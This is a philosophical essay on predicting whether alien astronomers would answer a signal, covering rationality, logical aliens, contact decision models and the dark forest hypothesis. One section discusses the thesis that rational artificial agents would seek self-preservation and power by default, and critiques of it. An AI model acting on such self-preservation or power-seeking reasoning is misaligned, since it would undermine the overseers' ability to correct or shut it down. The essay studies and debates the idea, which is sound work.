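Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from its circuits, and a programmer from its program, but its opponent does better by working out what a good move would be. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. As a rough rule, we assume that a system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs. We then predict that it will do whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires.

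These rules don't require the system to resemble the person making the prediction. Dennett thought we could take the intentional stance towards creatures on an alien planet, provided we had reason to believe natural selection had shaped them. Stich replied that natural selection favours beliefs that help a creature survive, and that these need not be true. For example, an animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most of them are harmless.

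Stich's main objection is that people explain each other's mistakes all the time without treating anyone as ideally rational. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich concludes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Dennett answered in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that such mistakes are harder to describe than they look, because several different accounts of exactly what the boy falsely believed fit equally well.

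Stich also compares two employees at a factory where there has been an explosion. Oscar, an engineer, had data that logically implied danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto, whose job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed, saw the light, remembered the instruction and says it never occurred to him to act on it. An ideally rational agent would have made neither mistake. Yet we readily excuse Oscar, while we look for a hidden motive when we hear Otto's story. Stich thinks this is because we can imagine ourselves in Oscar's position but cannot imagine failing as Otto did.

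Stich concludes that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. On his account, when we say that someone believes something, we are saying that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it ourselves. The similarity depends partly on which inferences the state leads to. When someone's inferences differ too much from ours, we can no longer comfortably say what they believe. Stich accepts that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires will therefore fail for "the exotic and the insane".

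The dispute matters more for a species unlike us than for our neighbours. Suppose the distant astronomers respond to our signal by sending it back for forty years with every third pulse missing. If Dennett is right, we should look for needs and beliefs that would make this sensible, even if no human would do it. If Stich is right, we might be unable to say what the astronomers believed because they are so unlike us. That wouldn't be evidence that they reasoned badly or not at all.

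Stich seems to be right about what people usually do. The experiments on false consensus, in which students used themselves as a guide to other students, fit his account well. Dennett's method could in principle work even for a very strange species, but it needs a theory of what any creature ought to believe and want, and Stich doubts that anyone has one. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying past, that food is there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty, and whether a person ought to want as many children as possible. Under Dennett's rules, we start from a creature's biological needs, and we do not know what the astronomers need.

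### Minimal rationality

Dennett admitted that no actual creature believes everything that follows from its beliefs. But he thought that a creature must draw some of the valid inferences open to it to count as having beliefs at all. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak similarly proposed that a creature with a given set of beliefs and desires must make some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate sound inferences, and must take some of the actions that those beliefs and desires make appropriate.

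Cherniak asks so little because no finite reasoner can be ideally rational. To check 138 logically independent statements for consistency with a truth table, a reasoner would need to check 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak calculated that a computer could not finish in twenty billion years even if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. This limit comes from mathematics and physics, so it also applies to the astronomers, however advanced they are.

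Minimal rationality is a plausible condition for having a mind. If a creature drew no conclusions from its supposed belief that a predator was near, and never acted on it, we would have no reason to say that it had that belief. But the condition is much too weak for predicting a particular choice, because it requires some appropriate inferences without specifying which. Cherniak allows that inferences that are hard for us might be easy for another creature, and the reverse. The astronomers might immediately see a consequence of answering that would take us centuries to notice, and miss one that is obvious to us.

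Some philosophers doubt that having beliefs requires much rationality. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that a mind could have a component, or module, whose beliefs and desires break the rules of reasoning most of the time. His model is Freud's id, which is supposed to satisfy a wish by imagining it fulfilled, as when a hungry baby pictures being fed. The argument requires only that such a module be scientifically possible, even if Freud was wrong. But an animal whose whole mind worked this way would starve. The module can survive because the rest of the mind, or a parent, finds the food. Gibson's argument is therefore more convincing about parts of a mind than about a species that has to look after itself and build radio telescopes.

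### Frege's logical aliens

An alien might be careless or slow and still accept the same laws of logic as we do. In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the logician Gottlob Frege considered the more extreme case of beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Some of his contemporaries thought that logic described how human minds work, so they would have had to say that the beings' laws held for them and ours for us. Frege himself called such thinking "a hitherto unknown kind of madness".

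It is unclear whether Frege thought that such mad beings could think. Willert (2024) sorts the interpretations in *Do Logical Aliens Think?*. James Conant and David Cerbone read Frege as holding that mental activity counts as thinking only if every part of it follows the laws of logic. This would make logical mistakes impossible, because a person who made one would not have been thinking. At the other extreme, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take Frege to mean that logical aliens do think, but very badly.

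Willert defends a position in between. He thinks that anyone who makes judgements, meaning that they hold some thoughts to be true, must acknowledge the authority of basic logical laws, though they may often break them. He compares this to chess. A player who accidentally moves a knight to the wrong square is still playing chess, and will take the move back when someone points it out, but a person who sees nothing wrong with the move is not playing chess. Similarly, someone who contradicts themselves and is embarrassed to discover it has made a mistake in reasoning, but a being that saw no problem with accepting contradictions would not be trying to find out what is true.

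This is a reasonable requirement, and creatures that build receivers very probably meet it, since they have to care whether a signal is there. But it applies only to creatures that aim at truth, and Willert points out that logic cannot establish whether any such creatures exist. Frege also wrote that our inability to reject a law of logic doesn't stop us from supposing that other beings reject it, only from supposing that they are right to.

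### The wood sellers

Wittgenstein gave a more detailed example in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He imagines people who stack timber in piles of various heights and price each pile by the area of ground it covers. They even justify this by saying that anyone who buys more timber must pay more. We might try to correct them by taking a pile they consider small and spreading the same logs over more ground. But they might reply that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. Wittgenstein says we would presumably conclude that they don't mean what we do by "a lot of wood", and that they have a quite different system of payment.

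If the wood sellers meant the same as we do, they would have to believe very odd things. Barry Stroud pointed out in 1965 that one of them could pick up as much wood as he could possibly lift, drop it so that it spread out, and find that he had just lifted more than he could possibly lift. The more closely we consider how such people would build a house or load a cart, the less clear it becomes what we are meant to imagine.

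Conant turned this difficulty into a general argument in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991). The aliens' laws contradict ours only if the aliens deny something that we assert. To do that, they need a sentence that means the same as ours, and it must therefore have much the same logical connections with other sentences. If it has those connections, the aliens are disagreeing with us within a shared logic. Otherwise they are talking about something else, or about nothing, and so are not contradicting us. Either way, we have not found a thought that is both intelligible and thoroughly illogical.

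In *The Logical Alien*, a review of the book in which Conant replies to eight critics, Strandberg (2021) says that Conant does not conclude that logical aliens are impossible. Conant thinks we should answer neither yes nor no to the question of whether they could exist, because the people who raise it have not made clear what they are trying to imagine. If so, we cannot rely on Conant to show that every species in the Galaxy shares our logic, because if the phrase "logical alien" has no definite content, neither does the statement that there are none.

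The example also shows that shared logic would help us little in predicting what others do. Suppose the wood sellers mean "covers more ground" when they say "more wood". Their reasoning is then sound, since a pile that covers more ground costs more, and this pile covers more ground. But someone who knew only that the sellers were logical would not have guessed that they price wood by the area it covers.

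### Languages we could use but not understand

Davidson thought that the idea of a complete failure of translation makes no sense. The philosopher Matti Eklund (2024) argues that there could be languages that represent features of reality in ways human languages cannot. Richardson's *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026) explains this idea and disputes part of it. The sentence "Socrates is wise" picks out an object and attributes a property to it, and human languages describe nearly everything with a small stock of such devices. An alien language in Eklund's sense would have different kinds of expression, or different ways of combining them, and might represent the world as containing something other than objects with properties.

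We could apparently get round this by borrowing the angels' words. If angels use the word "flurg", we can decide that our word F will refer to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund replies that F might refer to the right thing but would not represent it as the angels do. Richardson disagrees, arguing that the structure of a representation depends on how people read it. For example, the letter A could represent the fact that Socrates is wise, if people read the crossbar as Socrates, the upside-down V as wisdom, and the connection between them as his being wise. Richardson thinks we could likewise stipulate that F has whatever structure the angels' word has, though he admits that this may be impossible in practice.

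We might lack a certain kind of understanding. Richardson distinguishes knowing that a sentence means something from directly thinking what it means. A person could know that "flurg" refers to whatever angels call by that name, and even use the word correctly in conversation, without being able to have the thought an angel has on hearing it. Richardson therefore proposes that a language is alien to us if understanding it directly takes cognitive resources that human languages don't require.

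His proposal would limit what we can predict. We can often tell what other people will conclude by thinking about the same subject ourselves, which is the part of simulation that Heal defended. We could not do this with thoughts we are unable to have. If the astronomers' decision depended on such a thought, we might learn to translate their announcement of it and still have no idea what they would do next.

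### Intelligence that nobody recognises

Davidson's argument is more convincing as an account of whom we can understand than of who can think. Thomas Nagel made this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a species whose members never develop beyond the mental age of a nine-year-old human. They could not understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of them used Davidson's reasoning to conclude that no concepts could lie beyond their reach, that conclusion would be wrong, since we have such concepts. Nagel saw no reason to think that we are better placed to draw it.

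Werth (1998), in *The Anthropocentric Predicament and the Search for Extra‐terrestrial Intelligence*, thinks evolution has left human concepts "hopelessly 'earthbound'", and that we will not recognise alien intelligence unless evolution on another planet happens to repeat its history on ours. Like Davidson, he thinks we could not identify a radically different mind, but he concludes that we might overlook one. His claim seems too strong for the search for radio signals. We might notice a powerful transmission at a single frequency and find no natural explanation for it, even if we understood nothing about the sender's concepts.

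In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) accept that beings who could travel between stars would be more intelligent than we are. They reject the common inference that such beings would therefore understand us, or at least see that we are intelligent. Humans study fish without regarding them as intelligent in the way we are. Visitors might study humans in the same way, and might not recognise our cities, radio signals or equations as the work of intelligent beings.

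Szocik and Abylkasymova think it might be good for us if alien visitors did not regard us as intelligent, because they would then have no reason to strike first out of fear of what we were planning. They might still kill people by accident while landing, and care as little as a person who steps on an insect. They might also destroy all life they found, to prevent it from becoming intelligent.

Szocik and Abylkasymova have no evidence that such visitors exist, but their thought experiment only has to be possible to be a problem for Davidson's view. Suppose one of the visitors failed to interpret anything we say and wrongly concluded that humans have no thoughts. Davidson could reply that a more patient visitor would notice that humans say "rabbit" when rabbits run past. That may be true of humans and these visitors. But to use the reply in general, he would have to assume that any two kinds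 of thinker could eventually interpret each other, which is what his critics deny.

In the contact case, the astronomers have already recognised our transmissions as artificial, so they are not like these visitors. Neither is any other species we could exchange messages with.

### What charity would tell us about the astronomers

Nobody has yet interpreted anything the astronomers say, so Davidson's argument supports at most the conditional conclusion that if we come to understand them, we will find them mostly consistent and mostly right. If we also grant that anything with a mind must be like this, we can expect the astronomers to have many true beliefs about their surroundings and to revise their plans if they notice a contradiction in them. This would support the likeness premise without induction from the human case, but only if "rational" means no more than having largely true and coherent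 beliefs.

With "rational" in that weak sense, however, the source premise becomes much harder to defend. It would be true only if being coherent and well informed were enough to lead us to answer the signal, or to keep quiet. But equally coherent and well-informed people disagree about which to do.

The astronomers could also share most of our beliefs and still disagree with us where it matters. Suppose we could interpret them only if they shared 95% of our ten thousand beliefs. They could still disagree with us about five hundred, and their decision might depend on just two of these, such as whether strangers usually attack and whether a reply that takes two centuries is worth waiting for. In the game with the invented payoffs, a small difference in how much one side trusted the other could change which choice was better. We can infer even less from charity about what the astronomers want.

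## Predicting from principles of rational choice

We could know that the distant astronomers are coherent and well informed and still not know whether they will answer. We can also try to predict them from the problems that any agent has to solve. For example, every agent has limited time and materials, and can rarely achieve its goals if something destroys it first. If principles about such problems apply to any agent that faces them, we can reason from those principles directly, without asking what we would do in the astronomers' place.

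### Scarce resources and simple ideas

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gives two arguments that aliens would think in some of the ways we do. One is about economy. He argues that a creature that perceived and remembered only whole scenes could not learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features, so the creature would never see the same scene twice. Grouping features into objects with properties avoids this problem. In his view, a mind with limited time also needs goals to decide what to do and what to think about.

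The other argument, which Minsky calls sparseness, is that very simple ideas have few near alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow explored this by listing Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Each machine follows a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols, so the machines can be listed one by one, but their number grows exponentially with the number of rules. Minsky and Bobrow examined the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most went round in circles. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky regards this as a fragment of counting. He infers that any mind that searches through simple processes will find arithmetic long before it finds a rival to it.

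He adds that nobody can change arithmetic slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, their difference, 6, would equal 0, and 4 + 5 would equal 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a shepherd could not count sheep with one.

The enumeration is limited evidence. The order in which simple programs turn up depends on the notation for writing them. For any two general-purpose notations, the lengths of the shortest programs for a task differ by at most a fixed number of symbols, but when the programs are only a few rules long, that number can exceed the length of the programs themselves. Evolution also modifies existing creatures rather than working through a list of processes from the simplest up. And Minsky himself decided which machines were interesting. Even so, if building a radio receiver requires something like arithmetic, the experiment makes it more plausible that the builders would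 arrive at arithmetic itself.

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". He thinks they may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of their surroundings. He also says he cannot prove that every problem-solver must, like humans, replace a hard problem with easier ones. He concludes that we could converse with aliens provided they are motivated to cooperate, but whether they would be is what we are trying to find out in the case of contact.

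### Whether another species would have our science

Carl Sagan and others argued that we would have physics in common with any aliens we met, because the laws of nature are the same everywhere. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1987) rejects this "one world, one science" argument. He accepts that there is only one world, but argues that science comes from an interaction between nature and the creatures who investigate it, and those creatures may have different bodies, senses and societies. He thinks their science could differ from ours in how they formulate it, what it is about and the concepts it uses. An intelligent species in a dark ocean, for instance, might understand currents far better than we do and never discover that there are stars.

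The physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that even time and causality might look different to aliens, and that they might develop technology without any theory behind it. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, ask whether a technologically advanced species need have any scientists at all. Humans, for example, brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing about yeast. Radio seems less likely to be developed without theory, since James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from theory more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any in a laboratory. But a species that could sense radio waves might have developed the telescope by trial and error.

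Minsky and Rescher disagree less than they seem to, because Minsky is talking about the simplest ideas and Rescher about a developed science. The astronomers must have some reliable way of telling what a receiver will do, so their knowledge overlaps with ours there. Rescher gives us good reason not to assume that the overlap extends much further. Even a species that knew the same physics as we do could have quite different aims.

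### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Some theorists think we can predict some of an agent's aims without knowing its ultimate goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts how Stephen Omohundro, writing about artificial intelligence in 2008, argued for this from microeconomics rather than from speculation about machine psychology. He reasoned that a rational system with almost any goal will protect itself without being programmed to, because it will see that it can make no further progress toward that goal once disabled.

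Nick Bostrom later turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because these would increase their chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that an agent with any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal.

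If this reasoning succeeds, the situation premise becomes easier to defend, because another species could want entirely different things from us and still have the same reason to protect itself.

Lane bases his dual-goals hypothesis about extraterrestrial behaviour on two of these goals, self-preservation and acquiring resources. He says that because humans are intelligent agents, we may use human behaviour to check whether a conclusion is plausible, but not as the basis for the conclusion.

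The two goals are too general to predict much, so Lane adds assumptions about what an advanced civilisation can do. It could meet its energy needs at home, and hauling materials between stars would be less economical than making things locally. The resource worth fetching from another planet is therefore information, which weighs almost nothing. Self-preservation means removing anything that could end the civilisation, and Lane thinks other civilisations would be the most troublesome threat. He imagines Defenders, who care mainly about survival, and Explorers, who are mostly curious, jointly controlling the search for other planets. The Defenders would veto any greeting, but both groups would agree to send hidden probes that watch inhabited planets and copy what is worth knowing. If a planet's inhabitants became too dangerous, the probes would end the danger.

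Lane says we can know nothing of a civilisation's ultimate goals. He then sets them aside because they seem unlikely to affect us unless they expressly involve less advanced civilisations. But if we know nothing of these goals, we can't say how often they would involve less advanced civilisations. A civilisation that wanted above all to convert or protect its neighbours would need to survive and learn about them, as Lane predicts, but it would treat them differently from how he expects.

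### From useful to rational

Having something can be useful even when pursuing it would be irrational. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Some people reply that a very capable agent could get such things with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is assuming something about the agent's desires.

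Gallow then asks what we could predict if we knew only that an agent was rational. He treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. The agent is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, and knowing how much it likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. If there are *n* options, and the agent may care about the option itself as well as its outcome, the probability that it takes any given option is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. In the contact case, answering, staying silent and attacking would therefore each have a probability between 25% and 50%.

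Gallow finds that random desires do make some kinds of choice more probable, including options that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent can take any one of ten prizes, which come up one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It will probably let the first prize go, since the chance that it likes that one best is only one in ten. But this bias can also favour risking death. In another game Gallow describes, the agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and if it survives it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will probably pull it. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but he concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false".

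Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. A living agent can bring about the distribution that results from doing nothing, and usually many others, whereas a dead agent is limited to that one. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely to prefer survival. The same argument applies to free information, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't.

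Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, which they can reach by several routes, whereas Gallow's may also care about the route. A species that would rather risk destruction than live in hiding, which it considered shameful, fits only Gallow's model. Tarsney acknowledges this gap but suspects that it would not matter much on average, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

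Tarsney also proves that we can't rank every pair of situations by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any outcome it chooses and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with all the others should take the first option, while an agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else should take the second. We therefore can't say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The astronomers face a somewhat similar choice, because silence gives them some protection against the worst outcome, while answering gives them a chance at something they couldn't get any other way.

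More recent work draws a sharper distinction between wanting something and being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor. Lane's theory needs the stronger claim that civilisations want to survive so much, and care so little about strangers, that they would destroy a whole species to remove a possible danger.

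Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from how many possible goals favour an action. Most ways of rearranging his values would have him rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Counting those rearrangements doesn't show how he came by his values. Species also acquire their desires through a particular history, so a random draw from all possible desires represents our ignorance rather than any real population.

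Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also dispute the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, keeping one's present goals. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require this, because an agent has to take the means only to the goals it has, and once it drops a goal it need not take the means to it. This matters for very long plans, because if rational agents may let their goals change, a civilisation that receives a reply in two centuries may not want what it wanted when it asked. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, makes the more basic objection that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts supports its alarming conclusions.

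### When answering pays

We can calculate when the astronomers should answer. Suppose that contact gains them *g* if we are benign and loses them *L* if we are hostile, that silence yields 0, and that they think we are hostile with probability *p*. The expected value of contact is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. This is above zero only if

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, contact has a positive expected value if the chance of hostility is below 50%. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, the chance of hostility has to be below 1/101, or about 1%.

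Silence yields 0 only if it keeps the astronomers safe, and it may not. They have a radio telescope and may have leaked signals for centuries. Suppose a hostile species would find and attack them anyway with probability *q*. The expected value of silence is then −*pqL*, and contact is the better choice if *p* is below *g*/(*g* + (1 − *q*)*L*).

| Gain *g* | Loss *L* | Chance *q* that a hostile species finds them anyway | Contact pays if the chance of hostility is below |
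|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

The astronomers may well share the principle behind the calculation, which is to weigh each outcome by its probability. Tarsney also assumes this principle, but warns that the assumption is substantive. A species that considered only the worst possible outcome would never answer if it thought silence was safe. Even if the astronomers share the principle, we don't know their values for *L* and *g*. *L* is enormous for a species that regards its own extinction as the worst thing that could happen, and modest for one that thinks all species end and would like to leave a record with somebody. *g* depends on whether the species values strangers' knowledge or company. Depending on those two values, a perfectly rational species that thinks there is a 5% chance we are hostile should either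 answer at once or never answer.

### The dark forest

The novelist Liu Cixin compared the universe to a dark forest in which every civilisation is a hunter who keeps quiet and shoots anyone he finds. As Lane explains it, the argument has three parts. Distance and difference prevent civilisations from trusting each other. Technology can advance so quickly that a harmless species becomes dangerous before anyone notices. And whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage, because the victim may not know that the attacker exists.

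In the dark forest argument, *L* is so large that contact is almost never worthwhile. Lane supports this with a remark by the American vice-president Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Cheney's rule is correct only if the possible loss is at least about a hundred times the possible gain.

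Hiding and striking are also different predictions. Suppose that striking would certainly remove the danger from us, but has a probability *r* of revealing the attackers to someone stronger, who would then inflict the same loss *L*. If they stay silent, they suffer that loss only if we are hostile and find them, which has probability *pq*. Even if an attack uses no resources, it is better than silence only when *r* is less than *pq*. If there is a 50% chance that we are hostile and a 2% chance that we would find them, attacking is better only if the risk of exposure is below 1%. Lane accepts something like this for civilisations that arise late, which might prefer to hide because older ones could be watching.

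The second part of the argument also weakens the third. By the time a weapon reached Earth, the signals that prompted it would be at least two centuries old. If technology can advance explosively, the target could by then have spread to other planets or learned to shoot back. Lane answers that a careful civilisation would already have probes nearby. That may be right, but it is an assumption about what civilisations can do and have done, and it does not follow from their wanting to survive.

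Lane also cites a game-theoretic analysis according to which striking without warning is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. But a game can have several equilibria. In the earlier game with the invented payoffs, a side that expects an attack does better by striking (3 rather than 0), while a side that expects peace does better by holding back (10 rather than 9). War and peace are therefore both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other.

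### Every civilisation and most civilisations

For the contact case, a prediction about most civilisations would be useful, because if 99% of them stay silent, we should not expect an answer. An explanation of why the sky is quiet has to apply to nearly all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, each with an independent 99% chance of staying hidden. We would expect ten of them to be visible, and the chance that all 1,000 are hidden is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of total silence, each civilisation would need about a 99.93% chance of staying hidden. Lane uses an estimate of some 2.8 million possible civilisations, and if 1% of those were careless, there would be 28,000 for us to notice.

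The civilisations need not be independent, since a shared principle could make them all hide. But the calculation about contact only gives each civilisation a rule, and civilisations with different values of *g*, *L* and *p* would reach different decisions from the same rule.

Lane's cleverer reply is that the dark forest needs only one hunter. If a single civilisation silently destroys every other that shows itself, the rest will be hidden or dead whatever they believe about hunters. If each of 1,000 civilisations has a 1% chance of becoming such a hunter, there will almost certainly be at least one. But by the same arithmetic, at least one civilisation will almost certainly broadcast, and at least one will build something too large to hide. To explain the silence, the hunter has to find all the others before we could see them, which depends much more on its abilities and head start than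 on its reasoning.

Lane notes what he calls a salient weakness in the dark forest hypothesis. Hunters could have come from planets billions of years older than ours, and we have never hidden, yet we still exist. He prefers his own theory because a civilisation that also wanted information would let us live until we became more dangerous than interesting. This explains our survival, but it relies on a different form of the claim about every civilisation. According to Lane, only one advanced civilisation would be active in a region at a time, and any successor would have the same motives. His explanation depends on those shared motives, because a successor with slightly less patience or curiosity would have killed us already.

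People make the same mistake when they argue that advanced civilisations don't exist because they would have colonised the Galaxy by now. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) calls it an "unsupported dogma" that such civilisations would expand. He compares an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star and uses ever more resources, with a "city-state", which stays near home and uses what it has ever more efficiently. In his view, creatures fill every available niche because natural selection favours those that do, not because they are alive or intelligent. A civilisation that had replaced its biological bodies with artificial ones would have no genes to spread and might lose the urge to expand. It would also have enough energy near home, since fusion in a star converts less than 1% of the star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of a burnt-out star holds at least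 ten times as much.

Ćirković's contrast shows that the goal of acquiring resources predicts little by itself, because an agent can get more to work with either by taking over new territory or by wasting less. Searches are also more likely to find a wasteful civilisation than an efficient one, since the city light and stray radio waves that astronomers might detect are wasted energy. A highly efficient civilisation might be almost invisible even if it isn't trying to hide.

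Ćirković criticises the claim that all civilisations expand better than he defends the claim that none do. He doubts that catastrophes can explain the silence, because they might not strike everywhere in a galaxy with many inhabited sites. The same doubt applies to his city-states, since one empire among thousands of them would be enough to fill the galaxy. He relies partly on surveys of other galaxies, which have found no civilisation that uses the power of a whole galaxy. This suggests that such empires are rare or impossible, but doesn't explain why. He also argues that city-states have a much longer history than empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen, but admits that this is his weakest argument.

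### Where the numbers come from

Lane's rule lets us test whether a prediction rests on principles. We delete the human examples and see whether the argument still works.

His argument that other intelligent species would spy mostly passes. He says espionage has arisen many times independently in human history, but he also gives a reason without mentioning humans. In a game such as rock, paper, scissors, knowing your opponent's next move is worthless if they know that you know, because they will change it. Any species that competes with another has this reason to gather information secretly.

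His argument that civilisations won't colonise the Galaxy is weaker. He lists the motives of human colonial powers, such as spices, minerals, prestige, security and the removal of unwanted people, and explains why none of them would justify settling distant stars. But we have no reason to think these are all the possible motives, except that they are the human ones. Cheney's remark has the same problem if it is meant to show that an advanced civilisation would react decisively to small risks. It is also one-sided as a check on that claim, because several states with nuclear weapons have lived next to each other for decades, each able to do the other terrible harm, and have not struck first. Lane accuses the early searchers of mirror-imaging, but he comes close to it himself when he infers what a civilisation would do from what a security official would do.

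The contact calculation passes the test as long as *g* and *L* have no assigned values. It implies that any species that reasons this way should be more cautious when the possible loss is larger, and that it has less to fear from answering if its enemies will find it anyway. These results don't depend on anyone's introspection, but we can't use them to predict whether a species will answer or stay silent until we put in numbers. Most people choose the numbers by imagining how bad it would be to lose everything and how good it would be to hear from someone else, so the numbers reflect human feelings about extinction and company. The resulting prediction is more precise, but roughly the same as what those people would have said if asked what they would do themselves.

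The formula still helps because it shows where we rely on introspection. If two people disagree about whether the astronomers will answer, they can work out whether they differ over the astronomers' fears, hopes or opinion of us, and then look for evidence on that point. To estimate *L* for another species without consulting ourselves, we would need to know what sort of history produces creatures that build radio telescopes, and what such a history tends to make them afraid of losing.

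## Evidence from evolution, animals and artificial systems

We cannot learn by introspection what sort of history produces creatures that build radio telescopes, but biologists know something about how abilities evolve. If separate lineages on Earth had independently evolved the same way of reasoning, that would support the likeness premise without anyone having to ask what they would do themselves. And if some animals reason as we do, humans are not the only known case of such reasoning.

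### When separate origins are really separate

In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked. Flight, for example, evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many such cases in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003). He argued that evolution keeps arriving at the same designs, including intelligence like ours, because only a limited number work.

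The four origins of flight are only partly independent. Pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved wings from a forelimb inherited from the same early land animals, while insects had no such limb. All four have a surface that pushes air downwards, because physics requires it, but only the three vertebrates have arm bones in their wings, because of their shared ancestry. To find out which features a problem requires, we should therefore compare creatures that started with different inherited traits.

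Eyes are a harder case. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, accepts that many lineages developed eyes after they separated, but notes that their common ancestor almost certainly had some sort of proto-eye and that they share the same light-sensitive proteins. By his estimate, these lineages shared about 3.5 billion years of history and then evolved separately for about 500 million, so they were independent for only about 12% of the time. He compares them to people working in one workshop with the same tools and materials.

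The 12% is a rough guide at best, because changes relevant to thinking did not happen at a steady rate. For most of those 3,500 million years our ancestors were single cells without brains. Two lineages that separated before either had much of a brain could have evolved their ways of thinking largely independently, even if their cells work in almost the same way.

### Big brains and long noses

Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960, thought the fossil record showed brains growing steadily more capable in all kinds of animals. Carl Sagan agreed, and argued that it is generally better to be smart than stupid. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that intelligence had clearly evolved in only one of more than 28 major groups of animals, the one that includes vertebrates, with octopuses and their relatives a doubtful second case.

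Lineweaver sides with Mayr. The best evidence for Drake's trend is a graph of brain size relative to body size over the past 200 million years, which rises towards humans. Lineweaver objects that scientists chose to plot brain size because humans have unusually large brains. An elephant who plotted nose length would find that its ancestors' noses grew longer over time, and might conclude that evolution tends to produce trunks. When Lineweaver removes our own ancestors from the graph, relative brain size stays about level in most groups.

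Dolphins, birds, and the group containing hoofed animals and carnivores are exceptions, since their brains grew after their ancestors separated from ours. Lineweaver attributes this to shared genes. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins, which lived about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and a set of genetic switches for adjusting that brain, so he expects the brain to have changed in the same direction in some of its many descendants. He adds that a big brain is not enough for a species to build a radio telescope, since dolphins have had one for about 20 million years and have not done so.

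He is right that our lineage can't show a general trend, but his explanation of the exceptions is less convincing. Shared switches explain how a dolphin's brain could grow, but thousands of other species had the same switches and kept small brains. Something about how dolphins lived must have made a large brain worth the energy it used, and the same could be true on other planets.

Lineweaver also argues that if no other species on Earth has human-like intelligence, we should hardly expect it in aliens, who are less closely related to us than any species here. But kinship is a poor guide to what a creature can do. Bats can fly like birds, even though they are more closely related to whales. Lineweaver acknowledges that his evidence is indirect and that he may be wrong, and he supports radio searches for extraterrestrial intelligence.

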